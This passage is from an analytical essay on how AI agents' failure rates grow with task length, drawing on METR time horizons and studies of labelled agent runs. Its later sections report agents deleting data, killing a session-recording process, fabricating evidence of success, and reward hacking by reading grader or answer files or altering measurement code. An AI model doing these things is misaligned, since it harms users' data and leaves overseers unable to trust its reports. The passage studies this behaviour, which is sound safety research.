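Ord considered the result for Claude 3.7 Sonnet close enough to the predicted 0.32, given the noise in the data. But the ratios for all three models are below the prediction, and those for the later models are further below it. METR's first figures for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, were 14.5 hours at 50% and 63 minutes at 80%, a ratio of 0.07. METR corrected an error in its method soon afterwards, and the 50% figure fell to about 12 hours, but a correction of that size would not bring the ratio close to 0.32.

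Reliability kept up with capability in the original data, where the 80% horizon doubled every 213 days and the 50% horizon every 212. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.6, however, the 50% horizon grew at least twelvefold and the 80% horizon only about fourfold. Both estimates for Opus 4.6 are very uncertain, so the true gap may be smaller. Still, anyone judging by the 50% horizons alone would have expected much more improvement in dependable work than METR measured.

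### How well the curve fits

Ord compared the half-life curve with METR's success rates for six agents. It fitted some agents better than METR's own curve did and others worse, but the two curves fitted about equally well overall. He preferred the half-life curve because it has one adjustable number instead of two and follows from a simple mechanism, a series of subtasks that must all succeed. He added that if this mechanism is right, agents are not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

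He claimed only that the failure rate was roughly constant, and he had run no formal statistical comparison. He also didn't know whether the pattern would hold outside METR's suite, whose tasks could all be scored by a program and never required the agent to deal with other agents.

People succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half and still more than 20% of the time on tasks of 12 hours, which is far more often than a constant failure rate implies. Perhaps people are better than agents at repairing their mistakes. But METR pooled people of different ability, which could produce the same pattern even if each person failed at a constant rate, because the strongest people would account for most of the successes on long tasks.

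A constant failure rate per human-minute also assumes that a minute of human work is comparable across task lengths. Fithian (2026) tested this in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, using 228 tasks and 26 AI models and letting difficulty rise unevenly with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes. That is hard to reconcile with a constant rate, under which an agent with a half-life of 30 minutes should succeed on 95% of two-minute tasks but only 50% of half-hour tasks. The nearly flat stretch also means that going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains.

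Time horizons also vary with the kind of work. METR found similar exponential trends in other domains, but with longer or shorter horizons, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to span several orders of magnitude. The November update included tasks that depend on judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and the METR researchers who scored them found none useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). A half-life measured on automatically checked code is therefore a poor guide to how long the same agent can work on other kinds of tasks.

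### A hazard that seems to fall

In February 2026 Ord gave up the constant rate. A reanalysis of METR's data had added one number, k, to the formula, which makes it a Weibull curve, a standard tool of survival analysis:

chance of success = 2^(−(t/T)^k)

If k is 1, this is the half-life model. The hazard falls as the task goes on if k is below 1 and rises if k is above 1. Every AI model had a k below 1, mostly around 0.6, while people had a k of about 0.37. A k of 0.6 means the hazard drops by 60% with every tenfold increase in human time.

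Ord was persuaded because k came out significantly below 1 for every model. A better fit alone would not have persuaded him, since a formula with an extra parameter always fits at least as well. He also noted that k had hardly changed as models improved over the years. Better models had a lower hazard at every length, but the shape of the decline stayed about the same.

METR's own curve, the log-logistic, has a falling hazard too, at least on longer tasks, and it fits slightly better than the Weibull. The choice between them matters little near the 50% horizon and a great deal for reliable work. For an agent with a 50% horizon of one hour, the formulas give:

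| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Success on a 4-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 19 min | 52 sec | 6% |
| Weibull, k = 0.6 | 9 min | 3 sec | 20% |
| Log-logistic, slope 1 | 15 min | 36 sec | 20% |

Both curves with a falling hazard give much better odds of success on long tasks than the half-life model does. The two curves agree on the four-hour task, but their 99% horizons differ twelvefold. In the fits Ord discussed, the difference was twentyfold. He concluded that horizons at a 99% success rate, which much useful work requires, are "deeply uncertain".

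METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. By the rule of three, measuring one would require an agent to complete about 300 varied tasks of similar length without a failure, but METR's enlarged suite had only 228 tasks of all lengths. Almost none of the tasks could be broken, either. If 2% were, a perfect agent would score 98% and appear to have no 99% horizon.

### Easy and hard tasks in one curve

A falling hazard might mean that an agent that survives the first hour has understood the problem and rarely fails afterwards. A mixture of hard and easy tasks can also produce the same curve, as the previous section showed and as Ord had suggested in his first essay.

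A mixture of hard and easy tasks can reproduce METR's numbers quite closely, even if the hazard stays constant within every run. If half the tasks of every length are hard for an agent, with a half-life of 15 minutes, and half are easy, with a half-life of four hours, its 50% horizon is about 45 minutes and its 80% horizon about 10 minutes. The ratio is 0.22, the same as o3's. The agent succeeds on 30% of three-hour tasks, whereas a single half-life of 45 minutes would give 6%.

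Zhao gives a simple check for whether METR's curve is compatible with a constant hazard within each task. If the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon, some mixture of constant hazards produces exactly the same curve. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is right at this limit and the later models are below it, so their curves are no evidence against a constant hazard within each task.

METR's repeated runs show that much of a 50% success rate on two-hour tasks comes from a mixture of tasks the agent can do and tasks it can't, rather than from accumulated chances of failure. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each of these tasks had been a coin toss, six runs would have given the same result on only about 3% of them. For most tasks near GPT-5's horizon, success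 therefore depended much more on the task than on luck during the run.

### What repeated runs add

Repeated runs can also help show whether the hazard rises, falls or stays constant within a task. If it is constant, the chance that four separate runs of a task all succeed is the same as the chance that one run would survive a task four times as long. In that case, the length at which four runs all succeed half the time should be a quarter of the ordinary 50% horizon, whatever the mixture of easy and hard tasks. The reduction is smaller if the hazard rises within tasks and larger if it falls.

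Zhao cites an analysis of METR's runs in which the four-run horizon was shorter by a factor of about 2.3 to 2.4, averaged over models. That corresponds to a k of about 1.6, so the same data that had seemed to show that the hazard falls as a run goes on now seem to show that it rises.

However, this calculation assumes that the first hour of an eight-hour task is as easy as a one-hour task, and Zhao's arithmetic chains showed that this can fail. Under the recommended settings, Qwen3-8B's error rate on steps 19 to 24 was 1.8% when the chain ended at step 24 and 13.4% when it continued to step 48. Each METR task has only one length, so the results can be identical whether the hazard rises during a task or longer tasks are harder from the start.

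The chains do allow a direct check of whether the hazard is constant within a single length, because a program can mark every step. If it were constant, the chance of 48 clean steps would be the square of the chance of 24. In Zhao's pilot experiment, the share of runs with 48 clean steps was 49.5 percentage points lower than that. The hazard was clearly higher in the second half of the chain than in the first, and a second model, gpt-oss-20b, showed the same pattern less strongly. One reason may be that later steps require finding the right entry further along a list. The result applies less to a coding agent, which can run its program, see a failure and go back, whereas these runs counted as failed from the first wrong value.

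METR's data support a modest version of the accumulation argument for ordinary errors. Agents succeed less often on longer tasks, and their success rate falls roughly as it would if many parts of the work each carried a risk of failure. But the data don't show that the risk per minute is constant, or even whether it rises or falls during a run, and differences between tasks explain a large part of the pattern.

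### Human minutes, agent steps and broken rules

A half-life in human-minutes doesn't give a per-step error rate. If GPT-5 took 50 steps on a task of 137 human-minutes, a 50% success rate would correspond to a 1.4% chance per step of an error that it never repairs. If it took 500 steps, the chance would be 0.14%. Both calculations assume that every failure comes from an error at some step, but an agent may also fail because it never knew how to do the task. As an agent improves, it may need fewer steps for the same work, so its half-life can grow even if its per-step error rate stays the same.

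METR also leaves out of its long tasks the kind of work that the product formula would fit best. It counts a thousand separate one-hour math problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people could split them up. It wants a long task to be connected work, such as debugging a system in which each repair reveals a new problem. An early misunderstanding in such work can spoil everything that follows, and an early insight can make the rest easy, so there is little reason to expect each step to succeed or fail independently of the others.

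The horizons contain even less information about violations, because METR scores whether the agent completed the task. METR does look for reward hacking, first with language models and keyword searches and then with human reviewers, who can change a run's score. A run in which the agent cheated may therefore count as a failure, just like one in which it got stuck, while a run in which the agent solved the task but deleted a file it had no permission to touch can still count as a success. When METR revised its suite in *Time Horizon 1.1*, it also changed or removed tasks that were easy to reward-hack. This makes the suite a better measure of competence but removes some of the opportunities to cheat that a study of violations would need.

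## Agent runs labelled step by step

METR's success rates show how often agents fail, but not where their runs go wrong. To find where, someone has to read the runs and mark each step as right or wrong. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) analyzed 2,518 runs this way in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* and released a selection as a benchmark called TRAVERSE. The full collection has 1,851 runs on terminal tasks (where an agent operates a computer through typed commands), 565 on software repairs and 102 on biology data. Terminal runs averaged 33 steps, software runs 28 and biology runs 10.

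A step counts as wrong only if the agent made a decision that changes something, the decision was wrong on the evidence the agent had at the time, and it led away from any path that could still solve the task. Just reading a file therefore doesn't count. A later step may make up for a wrong one.

Two annotators independently looked for the first wrong step in every run, and a third settled disagreements. Agreement was good for a hard task. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.77 for whether a run contained an error and 0.73 for which step was the first wrong one. None of the six AI models given the same task found the first error in more than a third of the faulty software or terminal runs. The labels for steps after the first error came from two earlier datasets. Rahman and colleagues checked and standardized those labels, but the agreement figures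 don't cover them.

Five models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, produced the software and terminal runs. Together they solved little more than a third of the terminal tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 solves 82% of the tasks in a later version of the same benchmark, so current agents probably make fewer errors per step.

### Errors in bursts

A step was much more likely to be wrong when the previous step was wrong, so lapses were not independent. In software runs, the error rate was 3.0% after a correct step and 40.4% after a wrong one. In terminal runs, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%.

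These numbers can go straight into the two-state model that Miranda proposed. For software, the chance of slipping from a correct step to a wrong one is 3.0%, and the chance of returning at the next step is 100% − 40.4% = 59.6%. In the long run, the share of wrong steps settles at

0.030 / (0.030 + 0.596) ≈ 4.8%

If each step carries a 3.0% risk of error while the run is still error-free, 57% of 28-step runs (1 − 0.97^28) contain at least one error. If the 4.8% of steps that are wrong occurred independently, 75% of runs would contain one. Errors that come in bursts affect fewer runs, with more wrong steps in each.

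The published counts provide a check on the model. Annotators found 737 wrong steps across 259 of the 565 software runs, and 6,257 across 829 of the 1,851 terminal runs.

| | Software runs with an error | Wrong steps in each of them | Terminal runs with an error | Wrong steps in each of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 75% | 1.8 | 98% | 3.8 |
| Two-state model | 57% | 2.3 | 83% | 4.3 |
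| Labelled runs | 46% | 2.8 | 45% | 7.5 |

The two-state model fits the labelled runs better than assuming independent errors does, but it is still far off for terminal tasks. Differences in run length explain some of the gap, since short runs are more likely to stay clean. But under the model, a run of only 11 steps already has a 45% risk of an error, and the median terminal run in the benchmark had about 25 steps. The errors are concentrated in certain runs, as well as following one another from step to step.

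### Carry-over or hard tasks

A mix of easy and hard tasks would produce that concentration and can be mistaken for carry-over. It probably explains part of the jump from 3.0% to 40.4%.

We can roughly estimate the size of that part by leaving out the runs without an error. About 10% of steps are wrong in the remaining software runs, and about 22% in the remaining terminal runs. If these runs were about equally hard and errors fell at random within them, the risk of another error after a wrong step would be close to those averages. The observed risks of 40.4% and 58.1% are far higher, so either errors also cluster within runs or a few runs are much worse than the rest.

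Wrong steps can still cluster within a run even if one doesn't make the next more likely. The agent may have reached a difficult part of the task, where every step is risky regardless of what came before. One misunderstanding can also lead to several steps being labelled wrong. Agents in these runs often repeated a command that had just failed, and annotators could mark each repetition as wrong.

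Rahman and colleagues had AI judges label each error as either new or a consequence of an earlier one. The share of new errors fell from 58% in the first third of a run to 39% in the last third. This would happen if earlier errors caused later ones, but the result depends on an AI judge's interpretation of what caused each error, and two judges agreed only moderately on which errors were new (kappa 0.64).

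Comparing steps within the same run holds both the task and the model fixed. Lee (2026), in *Capable but Unreliable*, did this with a benchmark on which 22 models had each attempted 108 tasks three times, using tools such as calendars, spreadsheets and databases. Lee kept the cases in which the same model had both succeeded and failed at the same task. A tool call counted as "off-path" if half or fewer of the successful runs for that task used that tool. After allowing for each run's overall tendency to make off-path calls, a call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to be off-path if the previous call was, compared with a baseline of 18.1%.

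But an off-path call may not be an error. An agent that picks an unusual but workable approach will probably use the same unusual tool several times in a row. The effect was 24.7 points in runs that failed and 20.7 in runs that succeeded, so most of it was present even when the agent succeeded. Lee's result shows that agents tend to continue in the direction they have taken, which is a weaker finding than that one error makes another more likely.

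Lee also found that successful and failed runs used the usual tools to about the same extent through the first half, and differed clearly only near the end. Lee concludes that failure comes from gradual drift, not from one early mistake. But the measure covers only tool names, so it can miss an early mistake. An agent that misreads the task at step 3 may still call the same tools as a successful agent, but with the wrong inputs.

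### Planting errors in the history

An experimenter can avoid these difficulties by putting errors into the record while keeping the task the same. Sinha and colleagues did this with a very simple task. The model received a list of common words, each paired with a number. At every turn it was given one word and had to add that word's number to a running total. The experimenters replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured the model's accuracy at turn 100. They counted an answer as correct if the model had added the new number properly to its previous total, even if that total was wrong.

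Accuracy at turn 100 fell as the share of planted errors rose. The text was the same length in every version, so length can't explain the drop. Differences in difficulty can't explain it either, because the largest models, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were nearly perfect at turn 100 with an error-free history but did worse with planted errors. For these models on this task, earlier errors made later ones more likely. This is probably because language models learn to continue a text in the way it has been going, so after many wrong answers they tend to give another.

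The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models that reason before they answer. Their accuracy stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that training these models to get tasks right may have made them less likely to continue the pattern. The history also left out the models' earlier reasoning, and the researchers found that the new reasoning didn't refer back to past answers. A model loses little in the adding task by ignoring how it reached the current total, but a coding agent has to build on files it edited 40 steps ago, so it may not be able to avoid the effect in the same way.

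Sinha and colleagues also looked for the effect in failed runs from three more realistic agent benchmarks. They estimated that between 20% and 48% of the failures, depending on the benchmark, resembled it. They caution that deciding which steps in such runs are correct is a matter of judgment. They also selected failures whose descriptions mentioned repeated mistakes, and did not compare them with successful runs.

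Some newer models still do worse after errors. *Pigeonholing* (Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on questions where the conversation already contained a wrong answer, either suggested by the user or given earlier by the model. Performance dropped by 38% on geometry problems and by 40% on coding problems. Going from one mistake to five lowered performance by another 14% or more. Both tests were small, and the model had already failed the coding problems once, so the drop on typical problems may be different. These were also chat questions where nobody pointed out the mistake, whereas a coding agent often gets an error message.

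In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) tested two more recent models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. They took 319 agent runs in which another model had stored a wrong value, such as the wrong meal in a weekly plan, and had one of the two take over from there. They then scored up to three of the values that still needed fixing or filling in.

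When the researchers added a note that identified the error and gave the correct value, the new model got 66% of these values right, compared with 51% after an empty note of the same length. When they instead rewrote the history so that the agent seemed to have stored the correct value, but left the wrong one in the plan, the score fell from 50% to 44%. Part of this is expected because in 272 of the 319 runs the stored error was itself one of the values scored. The note therefore supplied one of the answers, and the rewritten history removed any reason to fix the error.

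Even so, the result adds something the planted-error experiment could not show, because an error in the adding task exists only in the text and is gone once deleted from it. An error in an agent's run also exists in a file or database, where it can keep causing trouble after the text has been cleaned. Pakhomov and colleagues didn't vary the number of past errors, so we can't tell from their results whether seeing more errors is enough to make GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 commit more.

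### After the first error

Agents still solved the task in 72% of the software runs that contained an error, but in only 19% of such terminal runs. Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to feedback. A coding agent can see from a failing test that something is wrong and from a passing test that the repair worked, while many terminal tasks have no comparable check. Whether the agent's reasoning mentioned the error made almost no difference. In software runs, agents recovered 76% of the time either way. In terminal runs, they recovered 18% of the time when they mentioned the error and 16% when they did not.

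Their counts imply that agents solved about 76% of the error-free software runs and about 50% of the error-free terminal runs. Software runs with an error succeeded almost as often (72%), so the product formula, which treats any run with an error as a failure, would be badly wrong for them. It is a better approximation for terminal runs, where 19% of those with an error succeeded. Some of the difference between 19% and 50% must still come from hard tasks, which produce more errors and more failures.

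Failures are often hard to see from the end of the run. About 84% of failed software and terminal runs ended on a step that was correct in itself. In the runs Pakhomov and colleagues drew on, agents declared the task done 1,074 times. In 393 of those cases, a wrong value was in place, and the agent's own log contained confirmation that it had been stored successfully.

In about 43% of all failed runs, annotators found no single step at which the run went wrong. These failures are harder to fit into the accumulation argument, because a formula that multiplies the chances of correct steps assumes that a run succeeds if every step is correct. Rahman and colleagues describe them as failures that build up gradually, but they define a run without a first error as one in which every step is correct, so the labels can't show anything building up. Many slightly poor choices could add up to a failure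 without any one of them counting as wrong. The agent might also have run out of steps, or the annotators might have missed an error.

The share of failed runs with a turning point also seems to depend on what annotators have to record. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) labelled 1,794 runs on the same terminal benchmark, using five of the same models and two others. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels, and two people reviewed each run and decided on the final ones. The final labels mark a "decisive error" in all 1,184 failed runs, whereas Rahman and colleagues found no error in 43% of failed terminal runs.

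The two studies differ just as much on successful runs. Zhao and colleagues report that the agent recovered from at least one error in 71% of them. Rahman and colleagues found an error in only 23% of successful terminal runs, because they didn't count missteps that left the solution still reachable. Anyone putting a per-step error rate into the product formula has to choose between such definitions, and the choice can change the answer severalfold.

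In the failed runs that Zhao and colleagues studied, the median run lasted 27 steps, and the decisive error came at a median of step 7. The agent typically had one more step in which it could have recovered, and the first visible sign of trouble came around step 16. In one run, an agent tried to move into a project's folder at step 2. The command failed without a message, and the agent assumed it had worked. It then built an entire website in the wrong folder, and the first error message appeared at step 23, when it tried to save its work to the project.

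Early decisive errors are weak evidence against a constant error rate, because the first of several possible errors tends to come early. If every step carried an 8% chance of a decisive error, half of the 27-step runs that contain one would have it by about step 7. But that rate would make about 89% of 27-step runs fail, and only 66% of the runs in the study did. The same mixture of easy and hard tasks that undermined the two-state model could explain the gap.

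Successful and failed runs received error messages and similar signals about equally often, 74% and 72% of the time. Agents acted on at least one signal in 92% of successful runs, but they did so before recovery became impossible in only 37% of failed runs. This again suggests that recovery matters more than the number of errors, although signals may be easier to act on when the task is easy.

Wang and colleagues also found that agents rarely used evidence of their errors. They studied 95 failed runs, mostly by teams of agents answering questions. In 68 of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, but agents acted on it in only 7. A language model, Claude, did all the annotating, and there is no figure for its agreement with human annotators working from the same instructions. The typical fault entered 18% of the way through, based on 88 runs in which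 other researchers had already marked the decisive step. Claude's choice was within one step of theirs in 59% of these runs. It was earlier than theirs in 37 runs, usually because the wrong assumption was already in the agents' plan, so the human labels would put the typical turning point somewhat later.

In 26 of the 95 runs, a second error with a separate cause also contributed to the failure, as would sometimes happen if errors were independent. In 56 runs, Claude judged that restarting the agent from just before the fault would not have helped, because the fault lay in the plan, the instructions or the rule for stopping, and the agent would have repeated it. Nobody restarted the runs to check. If the judgment is right, agents would repeat many ordinary errors too, and a small random chance of error at each step describes those errors poorly.

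In Vending-Bench, a 2025 benchmark, an agent manages a simulated vending business by making easy decisions over runs that can exceed 20 million tokens. Wang and colleagues report that every model tested had runs that derailed because the agent misread a delivery schedule, forgot an order or got stuck in a loop. The product formula explains well why slips occur over so many decisions, but not why a business that could survive one late delivery derails permanently. Permanent derailment requires carry-over, or at least a failure to recover.

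### Unsafe actions in the same runs

Besides errors of competence, Rahman and colleagues looked for unsafe actions, including in runs that had passed their tests. They used a keyword search to find candidates, and an AI judge then read the whole run to decide whether each one was unsafe. The main judge flagged 65 unsafe actions. All were unnecessary for the task, 75% were irreversible, and in 97% of cases the agent acknowledged no risk. The most common were overwriting files (19), deleting data (17) and destroying databases (13).

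In one run, an agent that got the message "No space left on device" deleted the largest directory it could find. The directory held the only copy of a long-running experiment, and the run still counted as solved. In another solved run, the agent killed the process recording its session.

The runs contain about 75,600 steps, so 65 unsafe actions amount to roughly one in 1,160 steps, or 0.09%. If that rate were constant, about 2.5% of 30-step runs and 35% of 500-step runs would contain at least one unsafe action.

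This is a very rough figure. A second judge gave different results, and the number of solved runs with an irreversible, destructive action ranged from 3 to 14 depending on the judge. Several of the 65 actions may belong to the same run, which would lower the per-run rate. The agents also worked in sandboxes, where they may have been less careful with files than they would be on someone's own computer. The models are from 2025, except those in the small science set.

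The extrapolation to 500 steps is the weakest part. Many of the unsafe actions came late in long runs, when the agent was short of disk space or had nearly filled its context and cleared things away to keep going. A 500-step run might include no such situations or several, depending on how much free space the machine has. Nobody restarted the runs to see whether the agents would do the same again.

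Not all 65 actions broke a rule, either. The judge considered whether each action was necessary and reversible and whether the agent had acknowledged the risk, but not whether anyone had forbidden it. Some of the actions were probably just careless. But 54% of the 65 occurred at steps that the ordinary labels marked as correct, because deleting someone's data can be an effective way to finish the task. A low error rate therefore doesn't give much assurance that an agent is safe.

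False claims of success were far more common than destructive actions. Zhao and colleagues found that the agent backed up such a claim with made-up evidence in 26% of failed runs, or about 17% of all runs. In 84% of these cases, the fabrication began at or after the point where recovery was no longer possible. The two would tend to coincide anyway, because annotators located that point by looking at what the agent did next, and an agent that starts faking results has usually stopped repairing its work. Still, the timing doesn't fit a constant risk at every step. It suggests that agents rarely faked results while the work was going well and often did so once they were stuck. If so, longer runs lead to more fabrication mainly because the agent has more chances to make an ordinary error that leaves it with no honest way to finish.

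## Reward hacking in chained tasks and repeated games

Agents in the labelled runs mostly faked results once they were stuck, but those tasks were not designed to measure cheating. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) built tasks for that purpose and linked them in chains of different lengths, so the results can be compared directly with the product formula.

### Chains of dependent tasks

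The benchmark has four families of six tasks each. In one family, the agent cleans raw event logs, checks them against a specification, extracts features, trains a small model, evaluates it on hidden data, and tests it on corrupted inputs. In the others, the agent traces a fault through logs, speeds up a program, or rebuilds a dataset from scattered files. An agent gets either a single task or a chain of up to seven, in which each later task needs files that earlier ones produced. An agent that solves a task honestly makes a median of 12 tool calls, such as running a command or reading a file, so a chain of five tasks takes about 60 calls.

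The test software records every command and every file the agent reads or changes. Fixed rules then flag a run if, for example, the agent opened files meant for the grader, altered the code that measures its work, or submitted results without doing the work. Thaman checked 50 flagged runs and 50 unflagged runs by hand. Three of the flagged runs were borderline false alarms, and none of the unflagged runs contained an exploit. By the rule of three, however, up to 6% of unflagged runs could still contain an exploit. Since the rules found exploits in only 6.5% of runs, the true rate could be nearly twice as high.

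The instructions don't mention cheating or monitoring, so most of these exploits broke no stated rule. Anyone who had asked for the work would still object to them.

Thaman tested 13 models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, so the reward hacking rates are now of historical interest. They ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek-V3, which shares its architecture and initial training with R1-Zero, had a rate of only 0.6%. Both models had the same opportunities to hack, so the gap must come from how often they took them. R1-Zero's later training consisted of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for results, and that may have made it more likely to take shortcuts.

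### The jump at the fifth task

The exploit rate was low in chains of one or two tasks and somewhat higher in chains of three or four. It rose sharply at five tasks, to a mean of 8.1% across models, then levelled off or fell slightly at six and seven.

If every task carried the same chance of an exploit, the share of chains containing one would instead rise smoothly with chain length. If 8.1% of five-task chains contain an exploit, the chance per task is 1 − 0.919^(1/5), or about 1.7%. At that rate, the share would be 6.5% for four tasks, 9.6% for six and 11% for seven.

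If the per-step risk stayed constant, an 8.1% chance of an exploit over about 60 steps would mean that about half of 500-step runs contain one. If the cumulative risk stops growing after the fifth task, the share might stay close to 8%.

Thaman attributes the jump to what the agent can check. In the first four tasks, it can verify its own output, for example by counting rows. The fifth is the first task graded on data or conditions hidden from the agent. An agent that can't tell whether its honest work will pass has more reason to take a shortcut. On this account, the fifth task matters because it presents a new kind of situation, not because it adds another equal chance to cheat. The plateau fits this account too. The sixth task also has hidden checks, so the rate should rise again if agents decided afresh each time, but it would stay flat if agents that do the fifth task honestly also do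 the sixth honestly.

The sample is far too small to settle this. Each model attempted only five chains of each length, for a total of 65 chains of five tasks. The 8.1% rate is therefore about five exploits, and five in 65 gives a 95% confidence interval of about 2.5% to 17%. A constant rate predicts exploits in about 11% of the chains of seven tasks, or about seven chains, only two more than at length five. Telling 8.1% from 11% reliably would take about 1,500 chains of each length. The jump itself may also be due to a few chains.

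Some of the published figures don't fit the sample that Thaman describes. No whole number of exploits in 65 chains gives 8.1%. Thaman also reports a rate of 0.4% for DeepSeek-V3 on data pipelines, but with ten instances of each of six tasks, a single exploit would be 1.7%. Perhaps the real sample was larger, or Thaman adjusted the figures in a way the paper doesn't describe.

The explanation also doesn't seem to fit the family about speeding up programs. That family's third and fourth tasks already include hidden tests, so it should jump earlier, but Thaman reports that all four families jump at the fifth task. It is also unclear what the seventh task in a chain was, since each family has only six tasks.

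Thaman also built chains from much smaller exercises, such as validating a file or counting the functions in a program. At length five, 2.3% of these chains contained an exploit, compared with 8.1% of the main chains. The number of tasks therefore can't be the only factor, though the small exercises probably take fewer steps. Thaman reports that exploits in the small-exercise chains also rose with length, but gives a figure only for length five, so we can't tell whether they jumped at the fifth task. A jump there would count against the explanation based on hidden checks, because nothing special happens at the fifth task in these chains.

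Another check is to compare chains with single tasks. Thaman's confidence intervals match a sample of 275 per model, which would be 240 single tasks and 35 chains, so the overall exploit rates, which average 4.6% across the models, would mostly describe single tasks. If each task in a chain carried the same risk as a single task, about 19% of five-task chains should contain an exploit (calculated for each model, then averaged). That is more than twice the measured 8.1% and just outside its confidence interval. One possible reason is that most of the risk lies in the fifth and sixth tasks, and a five-task chain includes only the fifth. Given the problems with the published figures, this is weak evidence at most.

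### Harder tasks and closed loopholes

Each task also has a harder version, with more data, more decoys, tighter limits and extra hidden checks, but the same shortcuts. Exploit rates were higher on the harder versions for all 13 models, including the two that never cheated on the standard ones. Thaman concludes that agents cheat when a shortcut is simpler than the honest solution.

But harder tasks also take longer. The median honest solution needed 23 tool calls instead of 12, so the exploit rate would rise even if the risk per step stayed constant. The table shows how much of the increase the extra steps would explain.

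| Model | Standard tasks | Hard tasks, predicted from length alone | Hard tasks, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 1.7% | 4.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.9% | 7.3% | 8.2% |
| o1 | 6.8% | 12.6% | 12.4% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 21.4% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 24.9% | 22.3% |

For the models that cheat most, the extra steps in harder tasks would explain the whole increase in cheating. For models that rarely cheat on standard tasks, the increase is larger than length predicts, but it is based on very few cases. The comparison is crude, because the step counts come from honest runs and a cheating agent often finishes much sooner. Still, the results on harder tasks are weaker evidence than they first seem that agents cheat by choice rather than through small chances that add up over many steps.

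Thaman then closed the loopholes by removing files the agent didn't need, protecting the grader, randomizing intermediate results and verifying each task separately. Exploits fell from 6.5% of runs to 0.8%, and agents solved about as many tasks as before.

Each of the four measures cut the exploit rate by between 20% and 42% when applied alone. These cuts add up to 131%, more than the 87.7% cut from all four together, because two measures can block the same exploit. If agents had usually switched to another loophole when one was closed, each measure would have achieved little alone, and the separate cuts would probably have added up to less than 87.7%. So most agents seem to have taken shortcuts they came across rather than set out to cheat by any means available. This result doesn't distinguish erratic agents from consistent ones, since both could behave this way.

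Among the models whose reasoning is visible, 72% of the exploits came with an explicit rationale, in which the agent typically presented the shortcut as an efficient way to do the job. A simple slip, such as confusing two files, is therefore unlikely in those cases. The rationales don't show that the agent would make the same choice again, and Thaman didn't restart any runs to test this. The sample traces in the paper are reconstructions of recurring patterns, so readers can't judge how explicit the original rationales were.

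### Projects that take hours

*SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found attempts to exploit the environment or the grader in 13.8% of 1,300 long agent runs. It tested 13 combinations of agent and model on 20 software projects, such as rewriting a large program in another language. Each project would take an expert between 40 and 400 hours, and the agents had between two and ten hours. The researchers examined every run with the help of an AI judge. If the risk of cheating accumulated steadily, cheating should be very common in runs this long.

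That is surprisingly close to the 8.1% in Thaman's five-task chains, which lasted at most 75 minutes if the 15-minute limit applied to each task. At the chains' rate per minute, a five-hour run would have at least a 29% chance of containing an exploit. However, Desai and colleagues tested newer models. Before the test, they also used an agent told to cheat to search for loopholes, and closed the ones they confirmed, so their long runs may have contained few opportunities for exploits.

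In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) report a much steeper increase with length. They gave coding agents tests of individual features, then scored the finished programs on hidden tests that combine those features. They treat the gap between scores on the provided tests and the hidden tests as reward hacking. At the 90th percentile of runs, this gap grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in program size.

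In some runs the agent plainly cheated, for example by memorizing the visible tests. But an agent that tries and fails to make its features work together produces the same gap, and weaker models had larger gaps. The result therefore reflects errors at least as much as cheating. Larger programs also have more connections between features for an agent to get wrong.

### Ten games in a row

Offering an agent the same shortcut repeatedly is a more direct test of whether it is equally likely to cheat each time, regardless of what it did before. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, did this with Hack-Verifiable TextArena, a set of text games in which the agent can also browse a small file system. They planted shortcuts there, such as a file containing the answer. A program flags every use of a shortcut, so nobody has to interpret the agent's behavior afterwards.

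In one experiment, GPT-5-Codex, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro played ten consecutive games of Wordle, a word-guessing game, and kept their memory of earlier games. Each model did this 20 times. The models often played several games before they first cheated by opening the answer file. After that, they almost always cheated again. Two other models never cheated in this setup.

This pattern would not have shown up in the share of runs with a cheat. Suppose an agent that has not yet cheated has a 10% chance of opening the file in each game. Over ten games, 65% of runs will contain at least one cheat, whatever the agent does after the first. But the average number of games with a cheat will be one if the chance stays at 10%, and about four if the agent opens the file in every game after its first cheat.

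For these models, the repetition rules out an independent chance of cheating in each game, but it fits both of the other explanations. One is carry-over, which Roth and colleagues suggest by calling hacking "addictive". The other is that the agent was willing to cheat all along but didn't know the answer file existed. Once it knows where the file is, cheating takes one command. An agent that always uses a known answer file would produce the same record, and its first cheat would come late only because it took several games to find the file.

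Another experiment favors the second reading, at least for two models. The researchers varied how hard the answer file was to find and ran each model 30 times at every level of difficulty. Qwen3.6-Plus and Kimi K2.5 cheated in every run when the prompt gave the file's location, and in none when they had to look for it. Whether these models cheated depended on whether they knew of the opportunity, though they may have taken being told the location as permission to use the file.

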